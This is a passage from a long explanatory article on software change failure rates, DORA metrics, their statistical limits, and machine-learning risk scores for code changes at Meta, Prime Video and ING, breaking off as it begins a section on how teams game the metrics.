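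A team should give every change the same window, whatever its length, and leave out changes whose window is still open. Otherwise the newest changes will look safest because they have had less time to fail. With a 60-day window, the failure rate for April's deployments isn't final until June 29. That delay is a problem for managers and a bigger one for anyone hoping to train a model on the outcomes. A team can publish a 7-day rate early and a 60-day rate later, as long as it doesn't plot both on the same trend line.

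### What a failure record must contain

Most of these errors are much easier to avoid while the evidence is fresh than to correct a year later. Some tools already collect part of that evidence. Atlassian's *What is incident investigation?* describes a view that lists code deployments, infrastructure and configuration changes, feature flags and manual change requests since the system was last stable. Staff can also mark a code change as the potential cause. A usable record needs the entries below, with "unknown" for any answer nobody has established. The right-hand column shows the entries for the shop's December card fault.

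| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What customers experienced, and how serious it was | The payment page rejected cards expiring in December, about one payment in twelve |
| When the harm began, when someone noticed, and when it ended | 9:00, 11:55 and 12:20 |
| The version involved and every change in it | Version 42, with seven changes |
| Anything else that changed since the system last worked, including flags, configuration and other teams' deployments | Catalogue deployment at 11:40 |
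| The change or changes that contained the fault | The rewritten expiry check |
| What triggered the fault, if it was something else | Nothing else |
| The evidence, who judged it, and when | A developer reproduced the fault with a December test card, and a colleague confirmed it the next day |
| Each repair, the reason for it, and whether it worked | Rollback to version 41, which ended the failure, then a revert of the expiry check alone |
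| The status of the other changes that the repair removed | Six harmless changes, which went out again in version 43 |
| The observation window, and the date it closes | 60 days from the deployment of version 42 |

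## What the failure rate captures and what it misses

A deployment counts as a failure only if a change caused a problem, somebody noticed it, and somebody decided that it needed immediate repair. *Measure Software Delivery Performance with Four Key Metrics* (Forsgren, Kim and Humble, 2021) compares the change failure rate to "percent complete and accurate", a lean manufacturing measure of the share of work that the next step in a process can use without correcting it. But the rate can change even when the quality of the delivery process stays the same, so a team can misread it despite tracing every failure correctly.

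### How a rate gets low

Suppose the shop's database fills its disk every few weeks and payments stop for an hour. Customers find the shop unreliable, but the failure rate stays at 0% because no deployment caused the outages. Harvey explains that DORA's recovery time metric used to cover any outage, including one that began in a data centre, until the researchers narrowed it in 2023 to failures that follow a change.

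The rate also excludes faults that never reach customers. In a footnote, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) treats a change that the team stops on its way to production as a success for the deployment process. That is reasonable for measuring how well the process protects customers. But the rate is weak evidence about the code as first written, because developers who make few mistakes can have the same rate as developers whose tests catch most of their mistakes.

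A team needs monitoring to notice failures. If the shop had no alarm for lost payments, and customers with December cards bought elsewhere, version 42 would count as a successful deployment. If the shop then added the alarm, its failure rate would probably rise, and a manager who saw only the chart might think the developers had become careless. Failures detected late also go uncounted if the team never corrects the figures for earlier months.

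Teams also differ in what they consider urgent. One team might fix a wrongly formatted delivery date within the hour, while another schedules the fix for next month. Only the first team records a failure, though both shipped the same bug.

Finally, a team can keep its rate low by avoiding risky changes. If it ships only new wording and colours, and keeps postponing the rewrite of its fragile checkout code, few of its deployments will fail. This may explain why, in the 2024 survey, DORA's "medium" group, which deployed between once a week and once a month, reported a failure rate of 10%, while the faster "high" group reported 20%. We can't tell from the survey whether the medium group wrote better code, tested more or took on easier work. DORA ranked the faster group higher, but says there may be no universal answer to whether frequent deployments or fewer failures are better, because it depends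 on the service and what its users expect.

### Severity and duration

Each failed deployment adds one to the count, whatever the damage. The December card fault blocked one payment in twelve from 9:00 to 12:20. If the shop normally takes 600 payments an hour, it lost about 167. If another version crashed the whole payment page and the team rolled it back after five minutes, the shop would lose 50 payments. The crash would look more dramatic but do less than a third of the damage. A misplaced logo that somebody fixed the same morning would also count as one failure.

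In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 21% of respondents said they generally restore service within an hour of a failed change, while about 15% said it takes more than a week. Two services with the same 10% failure rate could therefore give their customers very different experiences. Forsgren, Kim and Humble consider failure inevitable in complex systems that change quickly, so for them the key question is how quickly teams recover.

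Counting only serious incidents, as Meta and ING do, excludes trivial faults such as misplaced logos but still treats all the remaining failures as equal. A company could instead weight each failure by severity, say 1 for a minor fault and 10 for an outage. The total would then depend heavily on the weights chosen, and ten misplaced logos would count as much as one outage. A simpler option is to publish the number of failures at each level of severity, together with the harm in a unit customers would recognise, such as failed payments.

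### Faults that surface late

Some faults cause no trouble for months. Suppose a developer at the shop builds a page that shows an order when a customer clicks on its number. She forgets to make the page check that the order belongs to that customer, so anyone who edits the number in the web address can read a stranger's name and home address. The page works for everyone who uses it normally, so no alarm goes off. If a thief finds the hole first, there may never be a report. Even if a security researcher reports the hole 14 months later, the records will probably still count the original deployment as a success, though the emergency fix may raise that month's rework rate.

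A longer observation window would catch some of these faults, but few teams will wait 14 months to finalize their figures. It makes more sense to record security flaws separately, with the date each one entered the code.

Change failure rate is a poor measure of how hard code is to maintain. Suppose a developer needs the delivery charge on a third page and copies the calculation instead of sharing it. Nothing breaks. A year later, the shop raises its delivery prices, a colleague updates two of the copies and misses the third, and customers see one price in the basket and another at checkout. The colleague's deployment correctly counts as a failure because it broke the shop, but the earlier shortcut never appears in the figures, even though it made the mistake likely. More often, the duplication only wastes time, because every price change takes three edits instead of one, and a failure rate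 can't measure that.

### Why the rate doesn't fit with DORA's other metrics

DORA's researchers have struggled to combine the failure rate with their other metrics since 2014. They look for factors, which are qualities they can't measure directly and instead infer from several measures that rise and fall together. For example, people who run fast also tend to have a low resting pulse and to get their breath back quickly, so these three measures could form a fitness score. Shoe size wouldn't belong in that score, even if it were measured accurately.

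In a talk published by IT Revolution, Forsgren compares the statistical test to sorting cards into piles. A survey question that doesn't match the others ends up "in a weird pile". If she starts with five questions, she can throw out the bad one and still have four.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), based on more than 9,200 survey responses, left the failure rate out of its score for "IT performance" because it didn't fit with the other three metrics. The use of version control correlated with all three of those metrics, but no specific practice correlated strongly with the failure rate. Yet the same report says that high performers had failure rates 50% lower than medium and low performers. Both findings could hold if the top group stood out and the rest showed no pattern, but the report doesn't explain the apparent conflict.

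The rate still didn't fit well in later surveys. By 2024, DORA was describing it as a longstanding outlier that correlated strongly with the other three metrics but failed the statistical tests for combining all four into one factor. Measures can be correlated and still be unsuitable for combining. Tall people tend to be heavier, for example, but a score that averaged height and weight would be a poor measure of either.

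The rework question that DORA added that year was a better match. Its answers correlated with those about failures, so DORA now treats the two rates as one factor, "instability". The grouping is sensible, since a failed deployment often leads to a repair deployment, but agreement between two questions is fairly weak evidence for it. With only two questions, Forsgren can see whether the answers agree, but she can't single out one that disagrees with the rest, as she can with five. A respondent who has just had a bad month may well give high answers to both.

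A single "DORA score" is therefore a bad idea for managers. In the 2024 survey, more than half of the teams did not do equally well on throughput and stability. An average could give a fast team with many failures the same score as a slow team with few, even though the two need different help.

### Does a low failure rate help the business?

The best-known evidence comes from the 2014 survey, in which companies with high IT performance were twice as likely to exceed their goals for profitability, market share and productivity. But the researchers had left the failure rate out of IT performance, so this result doesn't show whether failing less often goes with higher profits. Their analysis of share prices has the same limitation. About 1,000 respondents had named their employers, which included 355 listed companies, and those with high-performing IT grew 50% faster in market value over three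 years. Puppet Labs calls this result preliminary and reports that the 355 companies outperformed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so they were not a typical sample.

DORA's 2025 survey provides more direct evidence, reporting that instability has significant harmful effects on product performance and burnout. The burnout result is easy to believe, since failures interrupt people's evenings. The product result is partly a consequence of the questions, which asked respondents to rate their product on its reliability and whether it does what it is supposed to do, among other things. Someone whose service breaks every week would rate it low on both, so some correlation was bound to appear. The same person also answered the questions about both instability and product performance. Stephens (2025), in *DORA 2025*, doubts whether developers can accurately judge their product's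 effectiveness from their position.

The "high impact, low cadence" teams are an exception, with strong products but unstable delivery. DORA presents them as a warning about speed without stability, though it also describes them as delivering slowly.

Critics of survey research would also say that correlations don't show cause. A profitable company can afford better test systems, so profit might lead to a lower failure rate rather than the reverse. Good management might also produce both the profit and the low failure rate.

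DORA has responded to this objection. In slides for a 2016 conference, Forsgren (2016) lists three ways to justify a claim that goes beyond correlation: following the same subjects over time, running a randomised experiment, or starting from a theory that predicts the result. She says the survey uses only the third. Where there was no theory to test, the researchers reported only correlations.

The 2024 report explains how DORA tries to rule out other causes. Its example is that people eat more ice cream on days with more shark attacks, because hot weather leads people both to eat ice cream and to swim in the sea. Among days of equal temperature, the link should disappear. DORA draws a diagram of what it thinks influences what, uses it to decide which differences to adjust for, and then compares respondents who are otherwise alike. It concedes that a survey captures a single moment and so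 can't show that the supposed cause came first. The 2025 report calls its results "principled comparisons" and acknowledges the limits of observational data.

Adjusting for confounders works well if DORA has identified the right ones and measured them. If good management is hard to capture in a questionnaire, adjusting for it will only partly work. Adjustment also doesn't settle whether profits or failures came first. A company could run a better test itself, for example by introducing canary releases in a randomly chosen half of its services and comparing failures, sales and staff turnover a year later. The DORA surveys alone don't support a claim such as "halving our failure rate will raise revenue by 5%".

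### How much of a change is chance

Even a stable team has lucky and unlucky months. If 2 of 20 deployments fail, the rate is 10%, but a team whose long-run rate is 5% or 20% could easily get the same result. A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The Wilson interval is a good choice for failure rates because it works with small numbers:

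(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of deployments, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 failures in 20, this gives (0.196 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192, or about 3% to 30%. The simpler textbook formula gives −3% to 23%, which includes impossible negative rates. If a team calculated a 95% interval every month, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true long-run rate.

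| Failures | Deployments | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0–16% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 3–30% |
| 9 | 100 | 9% | 5–16% |
| 20 | 200 | 10% | 7–15% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 9–11% |

A month of 20 deployments with no failures therefore doesn't prove that the failure rate is low. The third row is the example service from earlier. Its interval runs from just inside the 2023 "elite" tier to just inside the "low" tier, so which tier it landed in was largely luck.

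To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the change failure rate from 8% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly 2,500 deployments before the improvement and another 2,500 after it. At 100 deployments a month, collecting that data takes more than four years, and the software will have changed substantially by then. Most teams can therefore reliably detect only large changes. They can reduce the noise by measuring the rate quarterly instead of monthly, and show the remaining uncertainty by reporting a confidence interval next to the rate.

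These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that deployments fail independently. If a team ships the same broken setting three times in one afternoon, one mistake causes three failures, and the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. Wrongly attributed and unnoticed failures add error that the intervals don't include.

### More deployments, more failures

Suppose a team goes from 100 deployments a month to 200 while its failure rate falls from 10% to 8%. The rate has improved, but monthly failures have risen from 10 to 16, so the on-call engineer now handles one about every other day instead of every third day. To keep failures at 10 a month, the team would have had to halve its rate to 5%.

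Whether this is worse depends on where the extra deployments came from. If the shop is delivering twice as many improvements, its managers may well accept six more failures, especially short ones. If it has only split the same work into smaller deployments, customers get more failures and no more improvements, which is worse for them unless the failures are milder or quicker to repair.

The fall in the rate from 10% (10 in 100) to 8% (16 in 200) may be due to chance, because the intervals for the two rates, about 6–17% and 5–13%, overlap heavily. The 16 failures still happened, and customers experienced all of them. The rate, with its interval, is therefore the better figure for judging whether the process has improved, while the count is better for judging what customers and engineers went through.

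### What to read beside the rate

Finster, in *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics*, recommends balancing the DORA metrics with measures of effectiveness and sustainability. Nobody needs all of the following on one dashboard, but each one covers a particular gap in the failure rate:

| Measure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Number of failures per month at each level of severity | Shows the effect of higher volume, and separates outages from cosmetic faults |
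| Failed payments, or another count of harm to customers | Combines severity and duration in a unit that needs no weights |
| Recovery time | Separates five-minute failures from week-long ones |
| Rework rate | Includes urgent fixes for old faults |
| Share of failures that customers reported before any alarm went off | Reveals weak monitoring |
| Total downtime from all causes | Includes failures that no change caused |
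| Security flaws found, and how long each had been in the code | Covers faults that outlast the observation window |
| Time needed for a routine change, such as a new delivery price | Gives a rough sign of how hard the code is to maintain |
| Planned improvements delivered and postponed | Shows whether the team is avoiding risky work |

If the shop's failure rate falls while the share of customer-reported failures rises, its monitoring has probably got worse. If the rate falls along with the number of planned improvements, the team may have become too cautious. If the rate falls while all the other measures hold steady, that is good evidence that deployments have become safer.

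### Which comparisons hold up

The most reliable comparison for a service is with its own past. Even if the counting rules and observation window stay fixed, the failure rate can shift just because the team added an alarm, changed its threshold for declaring incidents or began deploying smaller changes. The team should mark the date of each such change on the chart and, if it can't recalculate the earlier months, restart the comparison from that date.

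Comparing teams is much riskier. The payments team may have a higher rate than the team that runs the help pages because its work is harder, its alarms are better and it fixes payment faults immediately. Harvey lists competition between teams among the pitfalls of the metrics. If nobody's bonus depends on the answer, a difference between two teams can still be a good reason to ask what one of them does differently.

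Companies can count failures so differently that the counting rules alone outweigh any real difference between them. Firefox's figure is seventy times Meta's, but that doesn't mean Firefox's developers are seventy times as careless.

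## Scoring the risk of a change before it ships

The failure rate describes deployments that have already happened, so the online shop can't use it to judge whether today's change to the payment page is safe to release the week before Christmas. In such weeks, companies have traditionally used a code freeze, which stops all or most changes for a while. A risk score is a model's estimate, before a change ships, of how likely the change is to cause an incident. A company can use these scores to hold back only the highest-scoring changes, which is called gating.

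### From freezing everything to holding back a few changes

Prime Video freezes deployments during live events such as American football broadcasts. Kurup and colleagues point out that a freeze blocks every change, risky or not. The blocked changes pile up, and urgent ones need special handling.

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) explains that Meta used to freeze code on busy days such as Black Friday, when an outage affects more users, and at weekends, when an outage disturbs engineers who are off work. At first the freeze stopped all diffs (code changes), and engineers objected because this included changes to internal tools that customers don't use. Meta then asked an expert in each area to list the riskiest folders. On past data, gating the diffs that touched those folders would have stopped 27.3% of all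 diffs and caught 38% of the SEVs (Meta's declared incidents), only 1.4 times as many as gating the same number of diffs at random.

A statistical model that scored individual files would have caught 56% of SEVs while gating the same number of diffs, and a model that scored whole diffs would have caught 60.8%. The diff model was better only when Meta gated more than about 20% of diffs. Below that, the file model did at least as well, because a small number of files accounts for most SEVs.

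The idea is much older than Meta's system. In 2000, Mockus and David Weiss published *Predicting Risk of Software Changes* in the *Bell Labs Technical Journal*. Mockus and colleagues cite it as showing that changes are riskier when they touch more files and safer when made by people who know the code. Meta's models also use both patterns. Mockus and colleagues describe the 2000 paper as a rare study in which developers themselves had marked the changes that caused serious failures. Researchers now call this field just-in-time defect prediction because the model makes its prediction when the developer submits the change.

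### How Meta calculates a Diff Risk Score

Meta calls its estimate the Diff Risk Score. When Abreu and colleagues described it in 2024, the production version was a logistic regression. This method gives each feature of a diff a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the features and the b's are the weights. Training adjusts the weights until diffs that caused SEVs in the past tend to get higher numbers than diffs that didn't. Meta's engineers calculated almost 100 candidate features and kept about a dozen:

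| What they describe | Features |
|---|---|
| The change | Lines added and deleted relative to the size of the file; whether the diff creates new files, or only new files |
| Its spread | Number of files; number of people who have modified those files |
| Past trouble and importance | Whether the file or its folder had an earlier SEV; whether the file belongs to a critical service |
| The files | Complexity; programming language |
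| The author | Whether the author created the file; how many diffs the author has landed |

None of these features describes what the code does. The shop's faulty expiry check would probably get a fairly high score because it is part of the payment page, but so would a spelling correction in a comment on the same page. The regression can't detect that the developer numbered the months from 0 to 11.

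Some of the weights also seem counterintuitive. In one version, diffs with more reviewers and files with better test coverage got higher risk scores. Mockus and colleagues explain that experienced engineers sense which changes are dangerous and give them extra reviews and tests, but some of those changes cause SEVs anyway. Meta didn't want developers to test less to lower their scores, so the team looked for other features that predicted about as well and gave developers a sensible way to reduce risk.

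A language model can use the text of the change itself. Abreu and colleagues took CodeLlama, a publicly available model for programming, and trained it further on Meta's code and past diffs to make iDiffLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned it on one narrow task, predicting whether a diff had caused a SEV. Each example contained a diff's title, test plan and code changes, followed by the digit the model had to predict, which was 1 if the diff had caused a SEV and 0 if it hadn't.

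A new diff comes without the digit, so the model predicts it. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token (a short piece of text), and after this training nearly all the probability should fall on "0" or "1". Meta calculates the risk score from those two probabilities. If "1" gets 0.04 and "0" gets 0.96, the score is 0.04. Gating requires a consistent ranking, and Abreu and colleagues considered a chatbot's percentage estimates unreliable, though simpler to obtain, because the model might use a different scale for each diff.

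The experts who review each SEV supplied the labels. Abreu and colleagues used diffs from one organisation within Meta and split them by date. The training set had 855,282 diffs from January 2022 to early May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused SEVs. The test set ran from July to the start of October 2023. A random split would have made the test easier, because the model could have trained on September's diffs before predicting August's, which it could not do in production.

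Only 0.23% of the training diffs had caused a SEV, so a model could have been right 99.8% of the time by always predicting no SEV. The researchers therefore resampled the training data to have five harmless diffs for each harmful one, but left the test data unchanged. The odds of harm were 1 to 5 in the resampled data and about 1 to 593 in the test data, so the score can't be read as the real chance of a SEV. Even if the model fitted its training data perfectly, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real risk of only about 0.8%. The scores can still rank diffs well by risk, and Meta uses that ranking to decide which diffs to gate.

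### The 2024 results

Abreu and colleagues measured what share of the SEVs came from the diffs that each model ranked as riskiest. This is the capture rate:

| Model | Gating 5% | Gating 10% | Gating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, not fine-tuned for risk | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
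| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The test set contained 305 SEVs. At 10% gating, the best language model caught 129 of them and the regression caught 85. At 50%, they caught 270 and 258. The researchers also tested the same language model without the risk training by feeding its internal representation of each diff to a separate classifier, and it did worse than a dozen hand-picked features. The larger iCodeLlama-34B, which had trained on Meta's code but not on its diffs, did worse than the smaller model at all three gating levels.

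The best model also worked on a second organisation at Meta, whose code didn't overlap with the first's. There it caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of 160 SEVs, compared with 11.9%, 26.3% and 84.4% for that organisation's own regression. This makes it less likely that the model had just memorised which files cause problems.

These models are old, and Meta has since changed the system. In August 2025, Meta said that a fine-tuned Llama model produces the score from both code and metadata. It listed 19 uses for the score, including choosing which tests to run and who should review a change. The company was also building models for configuration changes, another large source of SEVs, and wanted AI agents to write changes that reduce risk. Two papers from July 2026 name different models behind the score. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues)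 still uses iDiffLlama, while *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues) uses the much larger Llama3-70B. However, the second paper cites the 2024 result for the capture rate. A newer model may well do better, but readers can check only the 2024 figures.

### What a 42% capture rate means for developers

Gating the top 10% of diffs by risk score captures 42.3% of SEVs, but more than 99% of the gated diffs would not have caused one. The test set had 181,052 diffs, so the gate holds back about 18,100. Assuming one diff per SEV, 129 of these would have caused a SEV. That is 0.7% of the gated diffs, about four times the base rate of 0.17% among all diffs. The gate misses the other 176 SEVs.

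The capture rates also show how much risk lies in each part of the ranking:

| Position in the ranking | Diffs | SEVs | Diffs per SEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 113 |
| Next 5% | 9,052 | 49 | 185 |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | 514 |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 35 | 2,586 |

Across the whole test set, there was one SEV for every 594 diffs. The third row's rate, one per 514, is close to that average, so the model provides little useful information about that large middle group. It is more useful for the groups at either end. The last row may be the most valuable to a company that wants to ship during a busy period, because those diffs are less than a quarter as risky as the average.

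The word "captured" also overstates the result. All these figures come from replaying past data, and they show only that the model would have gated the diff. If the author lands the same code on Monday, the SEV happens then. That is acceptable for a weekend freeze, which is mainly meant to move trouble to a day when people are at work. To prevent the SEV, someone has to find the fault while the diff is waiting.

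### Why Prime Video's figures look so much better

Kurup and colleagues report much better results from Prime Video than Meta's. Their best model uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Its precision was 0.926, meaning that 92.6% of the commits it flagged were risky. Its recall, the same measure as Meta's capture rate, was 0.788, meaning that it flagged 78.8% of the risky commits. The data set had 2,980 commits, 149 of them risky, so the model flagged about 127 commits, about 117 of them correctly. It therefore captured 79% of the harmful changes by gating 4% of all changes, while Meta's best model captured 26% by gating 5%.

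The Prime Video model uses 28 features of the changed code, such as complexity, nesting depth and coding style violations. A language model extracts most of their values. The researchers left out the author's record and the history of the files, partly for privacy and partly so that the model would work on new projects. Complexity and structure mattered most, while the size of the change added nothing.

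They also asked language models directly whether a commit was risky. The best of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six labelled examples, had recall of 0.779 but precision of only 0.157. It found almost as many risky commits as XGBoost, but flagged about 740 commits to do so. Its F1 score (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)) was 0.26, against 0.85 for XGBoost.

Risky changes made up one in twenty commits in the Prime Video data, but only one in 594 diffs at Meta. When risky changes are rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms. XGBoost wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the safe Prime Video commits. With the same error rates on Meta's test set, it would catch 240 SEVs and raise about 600 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 93% to 29%. That is still about thirty times the precision of Meta's model at 5% gating. The difference in base rates therefore explains only part of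 the gap in precision, and it doesn't explain the difference in recall.

The small sample doesn't explain the gap with Meta's result either. With 149 risky commits, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 72% to 85%, and even 72% is far above Meta's 26%.

The choice of data probably matters more. Faults that recur in the 40 chosen packages may be easier to recognise. The researchers also fixed the ratio at 19 safe commits for each risky one, without explaining how they picked the safe ones. If those came from a different mix of code, the model could have learned to recognise the code instead of the risk. The directly prompted language model is a rough check because it was not trained on this data. It caught 78% of risky commits by flagging 25% of all commits, while Meta's older diff model caught 60.8% by gating 27.3%. The Prime Video data may be somewhat easier, or Sonnet 4.5 may be better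 at the task, but neither would explain XGBoost's near-perfect precision.

The remaining possible explanation is the way the researchers tested XGBoost. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the commits into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The split ignores dates, so the model can train on commits made after the ones it is tested on. Some of the 149 risky commits must also share a code review. If one commit from a review is in the training data and a nearly identical one is in the test data, the model can classify the second by its resemblance to the first. Decision trees are good at this, unlike a simple regression. That would also fit the oddly low F1 of 0.145 for logistic regression, which was a workable method at Meta. The same contrast appeared in the researchers' second test, which also used cross-validation, on a public data set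 of open-source commits.

The paper presents its precision and recall as results on "held-out 2024 production data", but they are identical to the cross-validation averages. Kurup and colleagues list a test that splits the data by date as future work, and they plan to run the model silently during live events to compare its predictions with what happens. The model may still be good, but until those tests are done there is little reason to expect 93% precision in production.

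A study at the bank ING shows how hard it can be to predict risky changes when the data is split by date. Kapel and colleagues trained models on eight months of changes, used two more to set the threshold and tested on the last two. The models' precision was 0.02 to 0.05, and 2.4% of all changes caused a serious incident, so the changes some models flagged were no riskier than average. ING's data differs a lot from Prime Video's, since the models use change tickets instead of code. Still, ING's base rate is about half of Prime Video's, while its best precision is about one-eighteenth.

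Kapel and colleagues also report a "weighted recall" of up to 0.93. This takes the share of harmful changes and the share of harmless changes that the model classified correctly, and averages the two, weighted by the number of changes in each group. It therefore doesn't measure how many harmful changes the model caught, and a model that flagged nothing would score about 0.98. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random harmful change above a random harmless one, is more informative. ING's existing rules, handwritten by staff, scored 0.55, barely better than chance, and the best new model scored 0.71.

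Other companies have tried the same thing. Kapel and colleagues mention two earlier systems built on IBM's data and a risk feature from the software company ServiceNow. They couldn't compare ServiceNow's feature with their own system because its technical details aren't public.

### What happened when Meta used the scores

Meta first seriously tested the file model over three days in July 2023. The model gated 26% of diffs. Authors could still land a gated diff if they gave an accepted reason, and many did, so only 17% of diffs had to wait until the end of the period. Mockus and colleagues report no major SEVs despite record traffic, which is encouraging, but three days don't provide much evidence.

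Meta then used the diff model in that winter's freeze, where it gated 16% of diffs. Mockus and colleagues call the model "enormously effective". Compared with the previous winter, engineers landed 42% more diffs and Meta had 52% fewer SEVs, so SEVs per landed diff fell by about two-thirds.

That fall is larger than gating alone could plausibly have produced. On past data, the diff model caught 60.8% of SEVs when it gated 27.3% of diffs, so it should catch fewer when gating 16%. Even if gating had prevented every SEV it caught, SEVs would have fallen by less than 61% compared with having no freeze, and the previous winter had a freeze. Something else must have helped, perhaps better testing, different projects or luck. The study had no control group to separate these explanations. It shows that Meta could let many more changes through without a visible increase in outages, which was the purpose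 of the project.

Meta similarly says that during a partner event in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". At the base rate in the 2023 test data, 10,000 changes would cause about 17 SEVs. If they all came from the safest half of the ranking, the expected number would be about four. Meta doesn't report how many SEVs the changes actually caused.

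The strongest study of a risk score in use is a randomised trial of code review. Over five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues assigned about half of 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% to the usual review. The other half got an additional expert reviewer, and a dialogue box asked for a reason if the author tried to land the diff without getting that reviewer's approval or otherwise resolving the warning. In this group, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more diffs, and 9.6% more diffs fell below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a diff to landing it rose by only 0.45%.

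These are signs of more careful work, but none of them measures incidents. The lower scores are the weakest evidence, because an author can lower a score without lowering the risk, and Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a model's output. The trial was probably too small to measure the effect on SEVs directly. If the riskiest 5% of diffs still caused about one SEV per 113 diffs, each half of the trial would have had about 70 SEVs. The extra review would have had to prevent roughly 40% of them for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

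To help developers see what is wrong with a risky diff, Liu and colleagues highlighted parts of it using a language model's attention weights, which measure how heavily the model weights each part of its input when producing an answer. They checked the highlights against lines that engineers had marked as the cause of past outages. They worked mainly with hunks, the continuous blocks of changed lines that a review tool displays. The top two hunks included a faulty line in 53.85% of the diffs, and a developer had to read 26.28% of the changed lines to check them. Highlighting the same share of lines at random would hit a given faulty line about a quarter of the time, so the method is roughly twice as good as chance.

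The test set was probably tiny. Nearly all of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/26, so it may have held as few as 26 diffs, in which case 53.85% would be 14 of them. Of the 55 users who sent feedback, 48 were negative, with complaints about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. Another problem with attention is that a heavily weighted line may have lowered the diff's predicted risk.

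### Choosing a threshold

At Meta, the people planning a freeze decide what share of diffs to hold back. They then run the model on three to six months of past diffs and set the threshold at the score that this share of them exceeded. Meta usually holds back 5% of diffs on weekends, 10% in intermediate periods and 50% in the most sensitive ones.

To decide on the share, a company needs a rough idea of what a delay and an incident cost. It should gate a group of diffs if:

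SEVs per diff × share of those SEVs that gating prevents × cost of a SEV > cost of holding one diff

Suppose one SEV does as much harm as holding back 400 diffs, and gating prevents every SEV it catches. In the ranking above, the riskiest 5% of diffs has one SEV per 113 diffs and the next 5% has one per 185, so both groups are worth gating. The next 40% has one per 514, so it isn't. Looking only at the total can be misleading, because gating the whole top half catches one SEV per 335 diffs. That is within the limit of 400, but only because the first two groups lower the average.

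If gating prevents only half of the SEVs it catches, the limit becomes one SEV per 200 diffs, and the second group barely meets it. On Black Friday, a SEV might do as much harm as holding 600 diffs, and then gating half of all diffs makes sense, provided the held diffs are properly checked.

A threshold chosen for one model can't be copied to another. At ING, the best-performing thresholds ranged from 17 to 99 on the same 0-to-100 scale, depending on the method. The measure used to pick the threshold should also match the company's priorities. Kurup and colleagues chose 0.2 because it gave the highest F1, which weights precision and recall equally, although they say that missing a risky change is worse than flagging a safe one. ING used F2, a variant that gives recall more weight.

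When precision is as low as ING's, engineers will soon learn to ignore a yes-or-no warning. Kapel and colleagues suggest using the score to rank changes as low, medium or high risk, so that experts spend their time on the highest and can dismiss obvious false alarms.

### How the models age

A risk model reflects the code, people and habits of the period it was trained on. Abreu and colleagues warn that theirs may get worse over time and need retraining. ING retrains its model every day, and in a test that imitated this routine, the model's main accuracy measure stayed fairly stable. Weighted recall varied more, and Kapel and colleagues attribute its peak in early September to a period when changes were few and closely supervised.

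The threshold can go out of date even if the ranking remains good. If developers start submitting larger diffs and the scores rise, a threshold that used to gate 10% of diffs might now gate 18%, causing more delays. Recalculating the threshold from recent diffs brings the rate back to 10%, but it also hides a real increase in risk, because the company will still gate 10% when a larger share of its changes is dangerous. The company therefore has to track the number of SEVs as well.

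AI-written code is a harder test for a risk model. Kurup and colleagues argue that their features still apply to it, since complexity and style describe the change regardless of its author. They do, but the link between those features and incidents could be different when AI writes the code. A model that relies on the author's experience has a more obvious problem when an experienced engineer submits a diff that a coding agent wrote.

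Using the score also distorts the data for the next model. Suppose the shop's model flags a change to the payment page, a second reviewer finds the December fault, and the developer corrects it before release. The change is then recorded as high-risk but with no incident. If this happens often, a model retrained on these records will underrate the risk of payment changes. One remedy is to record which changes got extra checks and what those checks found. Another is to give a small random share of the flagged changes only the usual review, outside the most sensitive periods, so that their outcomes stay comparable with the old data. The control group of 7,981 diffs in Meta's review trial is one such sample.

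## How teams game the metrics and how to detect it

Suppose the online shop's managers see a failure rate of 9% and promise a bonus to every team that lowers it to 5%. Goodhart's law predicts that once the rate is a target, it will become a worse guide to how safely the shop ships. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) gives an example from science, the h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. As the index grew popular, papers gained more co-authors and a larger share of self-citations, and both raise the index.

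A chart of the failure rate can look the same whether a team cheats or improves. One team might reach 5% by no longer reporting its smaller incidents, which makes its figures false. Another might ship dozens of trivial releases, which keeps its figures accurate, but its customers still get nine failures a month. A third might add a test card for every month of the year and actually have fewer failures.

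Teams can do more damage by changing their behaviour to improve a metric than by misreporting it. In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, the programmer Kent Beck calls the result "worse than inaccurate", because people make the system worse to produce the number. For example, a team that delays a repair to protect its change failure rate leaves customers with the fault for longer.

### Seven ways to lower a 9% failure rate

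The table starts from a month with nine failures in 100 deployments. Those 100 include the repair deployments, normally one for each failure. None of the seven methods improves the code.

| Method | New rate | Trace it leaves | Second measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
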